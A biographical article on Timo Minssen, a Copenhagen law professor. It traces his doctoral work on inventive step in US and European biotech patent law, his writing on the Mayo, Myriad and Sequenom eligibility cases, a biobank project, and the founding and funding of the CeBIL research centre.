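# Timo Minssen: Copenhagen law professor and founding director of CeBIL

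## Legal training in Germany and Sweden, and a doctorate on biotech patents (to 2012)

Timo Minssen is a German-trained lawyer and Professor of Law at the University of Copenhagen, where he founded and directs the Centre for Advanced Studies in Bioscience Innovation Law (CeBIL). He studies the law surrounding new medicines and technologies, and began with biotech patents before turning to biobanks, drug development, medical artificial intelligence and quantum technology. According to his university profile, he has published seven books and more than 200 articles and book chapters. He spent most of his first decade in research on the question of when a biotechnological invention is too obvious to deserve a patent.

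### Degrees and court training

Minssen studied law at Georg-August University in Göttingen and in 2001 passed the Staatsexamen, the state examination that completes university legal studies in Germany. His CV lists student placements at Swedish law firms in Gothenburg (1998) and Stockholm (1999).

Minssen then earned two Swedish master's degrees, a Master of Laws (LL.M.) in European affairs from Lund University in 2002 and a Master of International and Comparative Law from Uppsala University in 2003. In 2002–03 he also did court training, known as the Referendariat, with the public prosecutor's office and the district court in Lübeck, in northern Germany. This training ordinarily leads to a second state examination, which a lawyer must pass to become a judge or join the bar in Germany, but Minssen's CV lists only the 2001 examination.

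In 2003 he started as a salaried doctoral student at Lund's law faculty. In 2005 he received the licentiate, a Swedish research degree between the master's and the doctorate. He also studied molecular biology and Russian while working towards it. He received his Doctor of Laws (*juris doktor*) in 2012, and although his CV refers in places to a "PhD thesis", this Swedish degree is his doctorate. His German qualification is the Staatsexamen.

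Most of these dates come from Minssen's own CV. Lund's publication records confirm his two theses, *Patenting human DNA sequences in Europe and the US* (2005) for the licentiate and *Assessing the Inventiveness of Bio-Pharmaceuticals under European and US Patent Law* (2012) for the doctorate.

### Munich, Chicago and a Swedish company

Seven years separate the theses, and Minssen spent much of that time outside the faculty. He held a stipend at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, which then covered intellectual property, competition and tax law, from 2005 to 2007 according to the CV, or from 2005 to 2006 according to *Timo Minssen*, an older biography on the course platform Coursera. In 2007 he also worked briefly at the European Patent Office (EPO), the body in Munich that examines and grants European patents. From 2006 to 2009 he was part-time legal counsel at Magle AB, a Swedish life science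 company.

Sources give different titles for his other 2007 post, at Chicago-Kent College of Law in the United States. His CV has "Guest-Professor and course director" in one list and "Visiting Scholar with course responsibility" in another. A National Law Review biography, *Timo Minssen*, describes him as an Associate Professor who taught a course in comparative European and US patent law. He was still a doctoral student at Lund that year, so he probably held a visiting post with one course to teach.

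After lecturing part-time at Lund and Växjö in 2008–09, Minssen joined the Pufendorf Institute, Lund's new centre for interdisciplinary research. Its first project was on epigenetics, the study of inherited changes in how genes work that don't alter the DNA sequence. Lund University dates the project from August 2009 to August 2010. Minssen's CV lists his fellowship only under 2009, the year he also became an assistant professor in Copenhagen. According to a University of Copenhagen entry on a 2010 article about the group, he was its only lawyer, working with doctors, molecular biologists, psychologists, chemical engineers and anthropologists.

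### How the licentiate set up the question

In the summary of his 2005 thesis, Minssen described a public dispute between two camps. One regards DNA as a complicated chemical compound that should be patentable like any other. The patent offices in Europe and the United States had broadly taken this view, and patents on human DNA had become routine. The other camp regards DNA as the code of life and part of the common heritage of mankind, and rejects any private claim to it. Minssen saw little prospect of a compromise and did not try to find one.

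He turned instead to the debate among people who accept DNA patents in principle but disagree about how high the threshold should be and how much a patent should cover. The sharpest dispute in 2005 concerned partial sequences and sequences whose function nobody had fully specified, because patents on these could discourage useful research. The licentiate, the first part of the doctoral project, covered three conditions for a patent: whether the law allows patents on this kind of subject matter, whether the invention is new, and whether it involves an inventive step.

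At that point he still planned a broad study that would also examine the scope of protection and perhaps licensing. The finished doctorate covers only inventive step, but extends beyond DNA to proteins. The most likely reason he narrowed it is that US law on this point changed while he was writing.

### Inventive step in Europe, non-obviousness in the United States

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Minssen set out the conditions for one in the abstract of his 2014 talk, *A comparative US/European view on the law of non-obviousness*. The invention must be novel, useful and sufficiently disclosed, and it must be more than a self-evident combination of what the field already has. European law calls this last condition inventive step, and US law calls it non-obviousness. In later articles, Minssen took up the separate question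 of patent eligibility, which is whether something like isolated DNA is the kind of thing that can be patented.

Obviousness is hard to judge fairly because the examiner already knows the answer. Once somebody has found a gene, the route to it looks short. The EPO's remedy is the problem-solution approach, which the European Patent Office, in *D. Inventive step*, divides into four stages:

1. Determine the closest prior art, meaning the earlier public knowledge nearest to the claimed invention.
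2. Assess what technical result the invention achieves compared with that prior art.
3. Define the technical problem as the task of achieving that result.
4. Ask whether a skilled person, starting from the closest prior art and facing that problem, would have found the claimed solution obvious.

Suppose a known antibody must be stored in a freezer and an applicant claims a version that can be stored in a refrigerator. The problem is how to make the antibody stable at a higher temperature. The examiner asks whether the applicant's change would have been an obvious solution to a skilled person who has the knowledge of the field at the filing or priority date but has never seen the application. The applicant cannot rely on the stabilising effect if nobody could credibly believe that the change produces it.

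US courts work with a looser structure. In *Graham v John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to establish the content of the prior art, the differences between it and the claim, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. They may also weigh outside evidence, such as commercial success or the failure of others. To find a combination obvious, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, also required some teaching, suggestion or motivation to put the earlier pieces together, according to the law firm Finnegan.

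*KSR v Teleflex* (2007) weakened that filter. Teleflex had sued KSR for infringing a patent that combined an adjustable vehicle pedal with an electronic control. Adjustable pedals dated back to the 1970s, according to another law firm, Ladas & Parry, and KSR offered testimony that an engineer could have mounted such a control on an existing pedal. The Federal Circuit held that this showed at most that the combination was "obvious to try", which was not enough. The Supreme Court called this an error. Where there is a design need or market pressure, and "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions", a skilled person has good reason to try them. If one succeeds as expected, the result probably comes from ordinary skill.

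### In re Kubin and what was "obvious to try"

The dispute over pedals mattered to biotechnology because the precedent that the Federal Circuit had cited against KSR was a gene case, *In re Deuel* (1995). In *Deuel*, the same court had held that knowing a protein and a general method for finding genes did not make the DNA for that protein obvious. Because the genetic code is redundant, a great many DNA sequences can encode one protein, and a chemist could not tell from the protein alone which one occurs in nature. Under *Deuel*, someone who isolated the gene for a known protein by routine methods could still patent it.

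In the manuscript *Is In re Deuel still the law of the land?* (2008), Minssen examined whether this rule had survived KSR. A version appeared in IIC, an intellectual property journal, as *The US Examination of Nonobviousness After KSR v. Teleflex* (2008). The Federal Circuit in effect answered the question on 3 April 2009.

Marek Kubin and Raymond Goodwin had isolated the human gene for NAIL, a protein on the surface of natural killer cells, which help the body fight tumours and viruses. As Judge Rader (2009) set out in *In Re Kubin*, they claimed the DNA and not their method of obtaining it. The claim covered any isolated DNA molecule encoding a protein that binds the protein CD48 and is at least 80% identical to a specific 200-amino-acid stretch of NAIL, so up to 40 of those amino acids could differ. The application gave two DNA sequences but no variants within that stretch.

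An earlier patent, Valiante, had already disclosed the protein under the name p38, an antibody that recognises it, and a five-step protocol for cloning the gene. In outline, a researcher puts random pieces of DNA from human natural killer cells into host cells, uses the antibody over several rounds to pick out the cells that now carry the protein, and sequences the DNA inside them. Valiante did not give the sequence of the gene or the protein. Kwan (2010), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes the method as prophetic, which in patent law means that the applicant set it out without having carried it out.

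To decide whether it was enough that a skilled person would have tried this, Rader went back to *In re O'Farrell* (1988), which had named two situations where "obvious to try" does not amount to obvious. One is a search among numerous possibilities with no indication of which will work. The other is a promising new field where the prior art offers only general guidance. Kubin and Goodwin faced neither. They had a known protein, an antibody for it, a protocol and a good reason to want the gene, given the protein's role in the immune response. They stated in their own application that standard methods would recover the sequence, and cited the same laboratory manual as Valiante. Rader found a reasonable expectation of success, which is all the law requires.

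He also rejected two possible arguments for the claim. The protein's binding to CD48 did not make the claim patentable, because NAIL had always had that property. The argument that KSR should not apply to biotechnology because it is an "unpredictable art" also failed, since the record showed that cloning this gene was predictable.

*Research Discoveries after Kubin* (Vensko and Ferguson, 2010) reports that courts now consider general methods of isolating DNA when deciding whether the DNA itself was obvious, which they did not do under the old rule. Gene patents remained possible, and an applicant's position differs from Kubin and Goodwin's if the protein was unknown or the experiment had no reasonable prospect of working.

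Critics attacked the decision on its facts and its logic. Noonan (2009) argued on the blog Patent Docs that the judges had misunderstood crucial differences between the invention and the prior art, especially a paper on the mouse version of the gene. Rader conceded that this paper contained data suggesting the gene was not expressed in humans, but the rejection did not depend on the paper. Hans Sauer of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade body that had filed a brief in the case, told BioWorld that the court took KSR "a bit far". He thought the method was obvious to try, but Kubin had not claimed it. Rader drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, reasoning that because the claim recited only the sequence, small differences in technique could not save it. Sauer has a point, since nobody could have recited the sequence beforehand, but his argument would bring back most of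 *Deuel*, which the Supreme Court had singled out.

### The position Minssen took

The decision exposed a problem for the drug industry. Better laboratory methods make molecules easier to find, and so harder to patent, but companies must still pay for clinical trials. Minssen addressed this in *Meanwhile On the Other Side of The Pond* (2010), an article in Chicago-Kent's intellectual property journal that compares how the EPO, the British courts and the American courts handle inventions that were obvious to try. He argued for a flexible period of exclusivity, separate from patents, that a company would receive after successful clinical trials. It would cover drugs that are too obvious to patent but promise real benefit to patients. He presented this as a way to make up for governments not doing enough drug development themselves.

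The proposal helps explain why Minssen could recommend a demanding test in his 430-page doctoral thesis. He again left open whether DNA should be patentable in principle and addressed those who think it should. He concluded that patent offices and courts should apply the inventive-step requirement in a "properly balanced and stringent" way. He argued that well-defined, high-quality patents may prevent some of the problems people fear from DNA patents, or at least give other reforms a sound basis. He also discussed the danger of hindsight, the proper scope of a patent and how drug companies prolong protection for existing products.

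The test must be stringent enough to refuse patents for routine work, but balanced enough not to call work routine only because it succeeded. These aims conflict, and the formula does not settle where a judge should draw the line in a case like Kubin's. Minssen was also cautious about how much this one requirement can achieve, because in his view the harm DNA patents do depends on many factors before and after grant that his study did not cover.

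He was more direct in *Speech at US Patent Experts Conference in Naples Florida*, a post about the 2014 talk for the website of the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. He welcomed KSR because its flexibility had brought American law closer to Europe's, though he thought some of its statements deserved the criticism. He recommended recent British rulings to readers who feared that the American test had become too strict. These rulings followed EPO precedent closely and were friendlier to patent owners on "obvious to try".

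The European half of the comparison has become more complicated since the Unified Patent Court opened in June 2023 to hear patent disputes for a group of EU states. The court had to decide whether to adopt the EPO's four stages, and its Court of Appeal adopted its own framework in two decisions of November 2025. The patent firm Boult Wade Tennant compares this framework with the EPO's. In *Inventive step at the UPC*, a sponsored article from another firm, Cossu argues that the court's "holistic" approach resembles the EPO's only superficially and makes room for the hindsight that the four stages are meant to prevent.

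### Defence, review and prize

Minssen defended the thesis at Lund on 16 November 2012. The opponent, who examines the candidate in public at a Swedish defence, was Are Stenvik, a partner at the Norwegian law firm BA-HR and a former professor at the University of Oslo.

The American patent lawyer Harold C. Wegner reviewed the thesis under the title "The 'Problem' with the European Problem/Solution Approach to Inventive Step". He called it "superb" and required reading for anyone who wants to understand the subtle differences between American and European practice. He valued Minssen's challenge to the idea that near-identical wording in the two systems produces the same law. The passage that the Petrie-Flom Center posted as *Review of Minssen, "Assessing the Inventiveness of Biopharmaceuticals"* contains no criticism of the thesis, but the centre was hosting Minssen as a visiting scholar at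 the time and had an incentive to pick a flattering extract.

Lund gave the thesis its Oscar II award in April 2014. The University of Copenhagen's entry, *King Oscar award for best Jur. Dr. thesis*, describes the award as Lund's prize for the best doctoral thesis in law.

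## Academic posts in Copenhagen and visits to Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge (2009–2017)

Minssen had worked in Copenhagen for three years as an assistant professor of intellectual property law when he defended his thesis at Lund. According to his University of Copenhagen profile, he became associate professor of intellectual property and innovation law in 2013 and professor of biotechnology law in 2016. Biographies on Coursera and at Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences list him at the law faculty's Centre for Information and Innovation Law (CIIR) after each promotion. He also co-led, and later led, the Copenhagen Biotech and Pharma Forum.

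During these years he wrote less about obviousness and more about patent eligibility, which his doctoral thesis had left open. American law allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, but the courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. This exclusion often affects biotechnology, because genes and the links between blood values and disease occur in nature. The Supreme Court ruled on the exclusion four times between 2010 and 2014. According to *Sorry you asked?*, a later review of the case law, the four decisions upended decades of practice in biotechnology. Minssen wrote about the first three as they went through the courts.

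### Bilski and Mayo

In *Bilski v Kappos* (2010), Bernard Bilski and Rand Warsaw sought a patent on a method of hedging against changes in energy prices. The Federal Circuit had turned them down under its machine-or-transformation test, which a process passes only if it depends on a particular machine or turns something into a different state or thing. The Supreme Court also rejected the application, because hedging is an abstract idea, but it held that the test is a useful clue and not the only way to decide whether a process can be patented. A bare majority declined to rule that business methods can never be patented.

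The test mattered to companies that develop diagnostics, because a doctor who compares a blood value with a threshold may use no special machine and transform nothing. In *US Patent Eligibility in the Wake of Bilski v Kappos* (2011), Minssen and Robert Schwartz, a New York attorney who became his regular co-author on eligibility, generally welcomed the ruling. They argued that the Federal Circuit had misread Supreme Court precedent when it made one test exclusive, and that fixed legal certainty in high-technology patenting seems impossible without risking technical progress. They conceded that crucial questions remained open and that the lower courts had to work out a coherent doctrine.

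Within two years, a patent owner had lost its claims under the more flexible approach. *Mayo v Prometheus* concerned thiopurines, drugs for inflammatory disease. Patients break them down at different rates, so the same dose can be too weak for one person and toxic for another. Prometheus had licensed patents on a method in which a doctor measures the drug's breakdown products in the blood and treats levels outside a stated range as a sign to change the dose. *After Myriad*, a review of the law on genetic testing, describes how the Federal Circuit twice upheld the claims using the machine-or-transformation test. On 20 March 2012 the Supreme Court unanimously held them invalid. It regarded the link between blood level and dose as a law of nature, and the remaining steps as things doctors already did.

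In *The US Supreme Court in Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), Minssen and Nilsson reviewed what the judgment might mean for patents on biomedical methods and products and compared it with European views. In an article with Schwartz the following year, Minssen wrote that clever drafting might still help applicants avoid most of the judgment's "traps", but by 2016 he was much more worried.

### Myriad and isolated DNA

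Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. According to JIPLP (2013), the blog of an intellectual property journal, a group of medical associations, doctors and patients challenged claims in seven of these patents in 2009. They asked the courts to decide whether isolating a gene from the body makes it patentable. The trial court found every challenged claim ineligible in 2010. On appeal, a divided Federal Circuit restored all the claims to isolated DNA and one on a method of screening possible cancer drugs.

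Minssen covered the case in a four-part series that began in 2011. *Standing on Shaky Ground* (Minssen and Nilsson, 2012), the second part, examined the practical effects of the appeal ruling and the chances that the Supreme Court would take the case. Minssen and Nilsson thought it should, because the Federal Circuit's later decisions on software and on biological correlations had exposed a serious split among its judges, which left applicants in personalised medicine unsure what they could claim.

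The Supreme Court first sent the case back for the Federal Circuit to reconsider in light of *Mayo*. In August 2012 the same three judges largely repeated their earlier opinions. Judge Lourie treated a gene as a chemical for patent purposes, and reasoned that cutting it out of the chromosome breaks bonds and leaves a different molecule. Judge Bryson, in dissent, gave more weight to the genetic information, which is the same inside the body and outside it. Minssen and Schwartz (2013), in *Myriad reloaded and ready for the next round?*, found the judges' response to the Supreme Court's instruction cursory and thought it might well send the case back to the Supreme Court.

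It did go back. In *Standing on shaky ground*, the last part of the series, Minssen and Schwartz (2013) urged the justices to clarify their principles without categorically excluding important new technologies. They acknowledged the criticism that some early patents on basic research were far too broad, but argued that other controls already reduced the harm, including stricter thresholds for the remaining patent requirements, procedures for challenging patents after grant, and scientific progress. This is consistent with Minssen's thesis, since a patent office that applies the inventive step requirement strictly has less need to exclude whole categories of invention.

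On 13 June 2013 the Supreme Court held unanimously that isolated DNA is a product of nature and that isolating it is not enough to make it patentable. The court allowed patents on cDNA, which laboratories make from a gene's RNA copy and which lacks the gene's non-coding stretches. According to *Sorry you asked?*, Myriad later tried and failed to enforce claims that the plaintiffs had not challenged. The EU's 1998 biotechnology directive, by contrast, expressly allows patents on isolated genes.

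*Myriad* does not fit easily with the argument that other requirements, such as non-obviousness, can block unwanted patents. Several teams had raced to find BRCA1 in the early 1990s, and success was far from routine, so the patent might well have passed a strict obviousness test. The plaintiffs also objected to one company controlling a human gene, an objection that applies however much skill it took to find the gene.

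### A brief to the Supreme Court

The next dispute was over Sequenom's patent on a method of detecting fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood, which lets doctors look for abnormalities without putting a needle into the womb. In 2015 the Federal Circuit held the method ineligible under the two-step test that the Supreme Court had set out in *Mayo* and *Alice v CLS Bank* (2014). A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to something natural or abstract, and then whether the remaining elements add an inventive concept. Fetal DNA occurs naturally in the mother's blood, and laboratories already knew how to copy and detect DNA, so the judges found no inventive concept.

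On 20 April 2016 Minssen and Schwartz filed an amicus brief, a submission from outsiders to a case, asking the US Supreme Court to hear Sequenom's appeal. Ten European and Australian law professors signed it (Minssen 2016, *Amicus brief in Sequenom v. Ariosa*). In the brief, Minssen and Schwartz objected to a "rigid, atomistic approach" that breaks a patent claim into pieces instead of judging it as a whole (Minssen and Schwartz 2016, *In The U.S. Supreme Court: Sequenom v. Ariosa Diagnostics*). They warned that this approach would reverse more than twenty years of American policy encouraging countries to bring their patent standards closer together.

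CertPool's docket for *Sequenom, Inc. v. Ariosa Diagnostics, Inc., et al.* also lists briefs from another 19 law professors and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization. The Court considered the petition in conference on 23 June and denied it, although Federal Circuit judges had asked for guidance. Minssen's point about international standards was relevant to policy, but it gave the justices little legal reason to reinterpret a domestic statute.

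Minssen (2016) compared the American and European positions in *Separating sheep from goats*, a short comment written with Schwartz. European law bars patents on diagnostic methods that doctors practise on the body, but generally allows them for tests on laboratory samples. Minssen and Schwartz feared that diverging standards would harm advanced therapies and ultimately patients. If the Supreme Court would not clarify its test, they wanted more flexible periods of regulatory exclusivity, the kind of protection outside patent law that Minssen had proposed in 2010. They also mentioned better-funded prizes as an option for some diagnostics, but did not develop the idea.

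### Global Genes, Local Concerns

Minssen also worked on, and later led, *Global Genes, Local Concerns* (2013–2017), a project about biobanks, which store human tissue, blood or DNA with information about the donors. It brought together lawyers, geneticists, social scientists and philosophers. Medical Xpress (2013) reported at the launch that the university had chosen it as one of its interdisciplinary star programmes. The project received DKK 24,168,000, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Final academic report for the 2016 project "Global Genes – Local Concerns"*. Minssen's profile puts the funding at about EUR 3.6 million, but the sum in kroner converts to roughly EUR 3.2 million.

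The profile also lists him simply as principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project and answers to its funder. He took over the role in late 2015 from Jens Schovsbo, another Copenhagen law professor. He had worked on the project's legal side from the beginning, and the University of Copenhagen's *Global genes-Local concerns* (2013) records his talk on it at a workshop on 3 October 2013.

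The geneticists were looking for genes behind ciliopathies, disorders of the tiny hair-like structures on cells. They collected samples in Denmark and Pakistan, including DNA from Pakistani families in which the parents are blood relatives and some members have microcephaly, an abnormally small head. The lawyers and philosophers also used these collections as case studies.

Research of this kind crosses borders, but each country's law applies only within its own territory. When researchers send a sample from a Pakistani village to a laboratory in Copenhagen, the rules on consent, ownership and later use may differ between the two countries. International codes of conduct generally require written informed consent, which makes little sense for a donor who cannot read. Old samples also raise problems, because researchers may want to use them for diagnostic methods that did not exist when the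 donors agreed.

The legal team found considerable doubt about basic issues in collecting and using samples and data. It recommended that biobanks settle rights and duties through measures such as clear policies on intellectual property and transfers to partners, and dynamic consent, which lets donors revisit their choices as research changes. The team did not want every biobank to seek patents and thought some had good reasons to avoid intellectual property entirely, but it wanted publicly funded biobanks to decide early.

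The project's social scientists concluded that harmonised international ethics rules could work against donors. People in Pakistan, Denmark and other European countries differed widely in their hopes and fears, and in how they came to trust researchers. After interviews with families in rural Pakistan, the project's philosophers developed an account of how consent based on trust could be ethically valid.

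The project's final recommendations were for regulation that is both flexible and predictable. Contracts and policies partly reconcile these aims, since each biobank can write terms that suit its donors and partners. But they cannot override national law, so the cross-border conflict remains. The project had also set out to produce guidelines. By its 2018 report, it had collected examples from other universities and submitted an article on how to judge whether a university biobank is sustainable, but it had not yet drafted the guidelines.

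A closing conference in February 2017 led to the book *Global Genes, Local Concerns* (2019), which Minssen edited with Schovsbo and Janne Rothmar Herrmann. Its contributors, who include lawyers, sociologists, doctors and biobank staff, do not propose a single scheme. They examine how national biobanks can best contribute to new treatments, how biobanks coordinate with one another and where regulation gets in the way. According to a summary by Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, Kathy Liddell, John Liddicoat and Matt Jordan argue in their chapter that nobody has clearly defined "openness" and that harmonised access policies are largely a fantasy. They also doubt that biobanks should pursue such policies. The project's social scientists had similar findings about ethics rules.

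### BioSYNergy and CoNEXT

Minssen had a smaller part in two other large projects. BioSYNergy dealt with synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. CoNEXT prepared researchers to use the new neutron and X-ray facilities near Copenhagen. He was co-principal investigator on both, sat on their steering committees and led a work package in each. These titles and the funding, about EUR 3.7 million per project for all participants, appear only in his own profile, but the Coursera biography confirms that he led legal work on synthetic biology and on large facilities such as the European Spallation Source, a neutron source in Lund.

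The projects overlapped. Ana Nordberg, a postdoctoral researcher on BioSYNergy, wrote with Minssen in 2016 about European stem cell patents and how they compare with American ones. The biobank team also saw a link with CoNEXT, because a large biobank can operate as a shared research facility and face some of the same legal questions as a neutron source.

### Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge

Minssen's profile dates his stay at Harvard Law School to 2013–14, while the Petrie-Flom Center, his host there, gives only 2014. In *Thank you and farewell*, posted on 1 May 2014, Minssen wrote that he had left Harvard and begun work at Oxford on intellectual property and biobanking. The Oxford visit thus contributed directly to the Copenhagen project. He continued to write for Bill of Health, the center's blog.

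He spent autumn 2016 at Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, where he planned to finish papers on 3D bioprinting, gene editing, standards in systems biology, and the overlap between drug patents and competition law. None of the recent publications on the centre's page about his visit has a Cambridge co-author, but he later wrote *Mayo's impact on patent applications related to biotechnology, diagnostics and personalized medicine* (2019) with Liddell, Liddicoat, Mateo Aboy and Cristina Crespo of the centre. It is an empirical study of how the 2012 ruling affected applications at the US patent office. Glenn Cohen and Sara Gerke of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center joined the group to write *How does emerging patent case law in the US and Europe affect precision medicine?* (Aboy, Liddell et al., 2019).

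Minssen was also connected to these people through the biobank project. Its final report lists Liddell, Jane Kaye of Oxford and Nicholson Price, then linked to Harvard, among the legal team's collaborators, and all three wrote for the book. He may have met some of them through the project and others during his visits.

### Prizes

In 2017 Minssen received the Jorck Foundation's research prize, worth DKK 200,000, for achievements in biomedical innovation law, according to the biobank project's final report, which he submitted as its leader. His university profile is the only record that he also won a research prize from the patent firm Awapatent and was a finalist for the Wallenberg Academy Fellows, a Swedish programme that funds promising younger researchers. The profile gives no year or reason for either.

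## The founding and funding of CeBIL (2017–2026)

In 2017 the Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded Minssen DKK 35 million (about EUR 4.7 million) for a five-year programme in biomedical innovation law. The foundation is a Danish research funder that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company. The grant gave Minssen his own research centre and was about DKK 11 million larger than the entire budget of the biobank project. EurekAlert! published the law faculty's announcement, *New interdisciplinary research program in biomedical innovation law* (2017), on 17 November.

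CeBIL formally launched on 1 January 2018, according to Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, and held an opening conference in Copenhagen on 5 March. The acronym referred to both the centre and its first research programme.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation explained CeBIL's purpose by saying that relatively few truly innovative drugs win approval despite major scientific and technological advances. CeBIL was to analyse the most important legal obstacles, collect empirical data and propose new frameworks for developing and regulating medicines. Many candidate drugs fail because they do not work or are not safe, so law can explain only part of the shortage. But it does affect which candidates companies think are worth testing. Minssen had made that argument in 2010, when he proposed a period of exclusivity for useful drugs that are too obvious to patent.

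### The original studies

CeBIL planned five studies on separate problems and a sixth to combine their results with economics, ethics and business research:

- Antibiotics, and the incentives that could bring new ones to market.
- Drugs for rare and neglected diseases, including lessons from how American and European regulators responded to Ebola and Zika.
- Personalised medicine that relies on "black-box" algorithms, whose reasoning doctors cannot follow.
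- New medical uses for known drugs.
- Secrecy in the drug industry, and whether companies would innovate more if they shared technical details.

The study of new uses dealt with the difficulty of enforcing patents on them. For example, a company that discovers that an old heart drug also relieves nerve pain can patent the new use, but if other companies already sell cheap copies for the heart condition, a pharmacist may give those copies to a pain patient. The patent owner then has to prove infringement by people who are selling a legal product. CeBIL's researchers wanted to know how common these problems are, whether they have weakened the incentive to look for new uses, and whether rules for prescribing doctors or pharmacists would help. The Cambridge team also planned to ask whether the law should allow these patents at all, because critics say they prolong protection for old products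 without rewarding much innovation (*Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences*, in *Collaborative Research Program in Biomedical Innovation Law (CeBIL)*).

The secrecy study borrowed the idea of multiple equilibria from economics. A company that publishes its methods while its rivals keep theirs secret helps them and gets nothing back, so they all stay secretive and progress is slow. If all of them published, each could build on the others' work. Neither situation changes easily, because no company gains by moving first. The study was to examine whether regulators could help the industry move from secrecy to publication, and whether companies would accept it.

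### Why a new antibiotic earns too little

Antibiotics are a hard case for the view that stronger exclusive rights will produce more drugs. A patent keeps competitors away, but its owner earns money only when patients take the drug. Every use of an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria an advantage, so doctors should save a new one for infections that older drugs cannot treat, which reduces its sales. Sales are also limited because most patients need the drug for only a few days or weeks.

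Suppose hospitals give a new antibiotic to 5,000 patients a year at EUR 2,000 a course. The company takes in EUR 10 million a year, or EUR 100 million over ten years of protection, and must recover its development costs from that. It could earn ten times as much by persuading doctors to treat 50,000 patients a year, but resistance would then spread sooner.

Policymakers divide the possible remedies into push and pull incentives. Push incentives pay for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. CeBIL's list of these included partnerships between universities and industry, crowdfunding, and early research that competing companies carry out together. They lower a company's research costs but may still leave it with no reason to bring the drug to market. Pull incentives reward a company for a finished product, so the public pays nothing if the research fails. However, a small company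 may run out of money before it finishes.

The programme planned to compare several kinds of pull incentive. Longer market exclusivity is the most familiar, but it would only give a reserve antibiotic more years of low sales, so the exclusivity that Minssen proposed in 2010 would do little on its own. A health impact fund would pay companies according to how much their drugs improve health, which may also undervalue a drug that is rarely used.

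Delinkage separates the company's payment from the quantity sold. In the example above, a health system might pay the company EUR 40 million a year for access to the antibiotic, whether doctors use it on 500 patients or 5,000. The company no longer gains from overuse, but somebody has to decide what the drug is worth, and the public may spend years paying for a drug it hardly needs. CeBIL also planned to study an "integrated" version, in which reimbursement systems would pay a prize only if the company met targets for conserving the drug.

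The plan left open which of these would work best. Its questions were whether different kinds of resistance need different combinations, what European countries would have to change in their laws, and whether gene editing or phages (viruses that kill bacteria) could be an alternative to conventional antibiotics.

### Partners and affiliations

Minssen leads CeBIL as principal investigator, and partners run parts of the research. The first programme's partners were Harvard Law School, Harvard Medical School, the University of Michigan, Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, and Copenhagen's own Department of Food and Resource Economics. Minssen had already worked with many of the people involved through the biobank project and his earlier visits.

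Kathy Liddell of Cambridge led the study on new uses. Glenn Cohen of Harvard led the one on personalised medicine with Nicholson Price of Michigan, Carmel Shachar of the Petrie-Flom Center and Minssen, according to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences (2018). The Cambridge group had recently published two studies in *Nature Biotechnology* on how the *Myriad* ruling affected gene patents. For each of its five main studies, CeBIL planned to use the same methods, which include mapping all the patents in a field and following applications through the patent office.

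The collaboration also gave Minssen a continuing position at Cambridge, where the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences lists him as an Affiliate Member. This status is for researchers outside the Cambridge law faculty who represent the centre or work on its projects. CeBIL's *Collaboration* page lists Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center as a core partner through its faculty director, Cohen, but does not list a Harvard post for Minssen.

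### What the first programme produced

In 2023 the Novo Nordisk Foundation listed the programme's achievements for 2018–2022, including more than 200 peer-reviewed journal articles, five books, and advice to the World Health Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the OECD, the EU and national governments. CeBIL also headed INAMRSS, an international network on antimicrobial resistance. Mikkel Skovborg, the foundation's senior vice president for innovation, said that CeBIL had "delivered above and beyond".

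The totals cover the whole programme, including the partners abroad. The similar figure on Minssen's university profile, more than 200 articles and book chapters, covers his entire career. The totals come from the funder, which published them when it announced a larger grant to the same team. According to a question put to a minister in the Danish parliament, the foundation collects systematic yearly reports from its grant holders, so CeBIL probably supplied the numbers.

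The foundation's list is good evidence that the programme was busy. It is weaker evidence of influence, because it names no law or policy that changed as a result of the advice. Minssen said in the same announcement that the programme had "influenced policy", but gave no example.

### The second grant and the move towards applied work

The foundation awarded up to DKK 50 million (about EUR 6.7 million) for a successor, the International Collaborative Bioscience Innovation & Law (Inter-CeBIL) Programme, which runs from 2023 to 2028. CeBIL announced it on 25 October 2023 in *Tackling legal and regulatory barriers to health and life science innovations*. The University of Copenhagen received the grant, but the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences describes it as money for a consortium to share.

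Inter-CeBIL has three research areas:

1. Advanced medical computing, including AI and quantum technologies.
2. Pandemic preparedness and antimicrobial resistance.
3. Sustainable innovation and "biosolutions".

The Technical University of Denmark joined as a core partner. Its representative, Ole Lund, works on bioinformatics and machine learning, so the programme's leaders now include a technical specialist as well as lawyers. Michigan is no longer a core partner, although Price remains a research fellow.

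Minssen wanted the new programme to have "more applied and tangible effects at the ground level". CeBIL plans to write policy papers, propose industry standards, develop model contracts and give legal support to medical researchers, companies and business incubators. The antibiotics research continues, with more attention to how the law could reward hospitals and others for using the drugs carefully. The third area covers long-running disputes over drug prices, product liability and how soon cheap copies may enter the market.

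CeBIL still called itself the Centre for Advanced Studies in Biomedical Innovation Law in the October 2023 announcement, but by February 2025 it had replaced "Biomedical" with "Bioscience" on its news pages. The new name fits its programme, which now extends beyond medicine.

The Copenhagen team has grown. CeBIL's page on the first programme lists four internal researchers, including Minssen, while its page on Inter-CeBIL lists ten: Minssen, an associate professor, two assistant professors, five postdocs and a doctoral student. Another 23 people, all but one at other institutions, are research fellows or affiliates. They include Kevin Outterson of Boston University, who spoke on antibiotic innovation at the 2018 launch.

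At least nine visiting researchers stayed at the centre in 2025, for between a week and more than five months, according to the news feed of CeBIL (2026). Two more came in the first half of 2026. In 2025, Minssen and Jens Schovsbo, his predecessor as leader of the biobank project, hosted the 43rd congress of ATRIP, an international association of intellectual property scholars.

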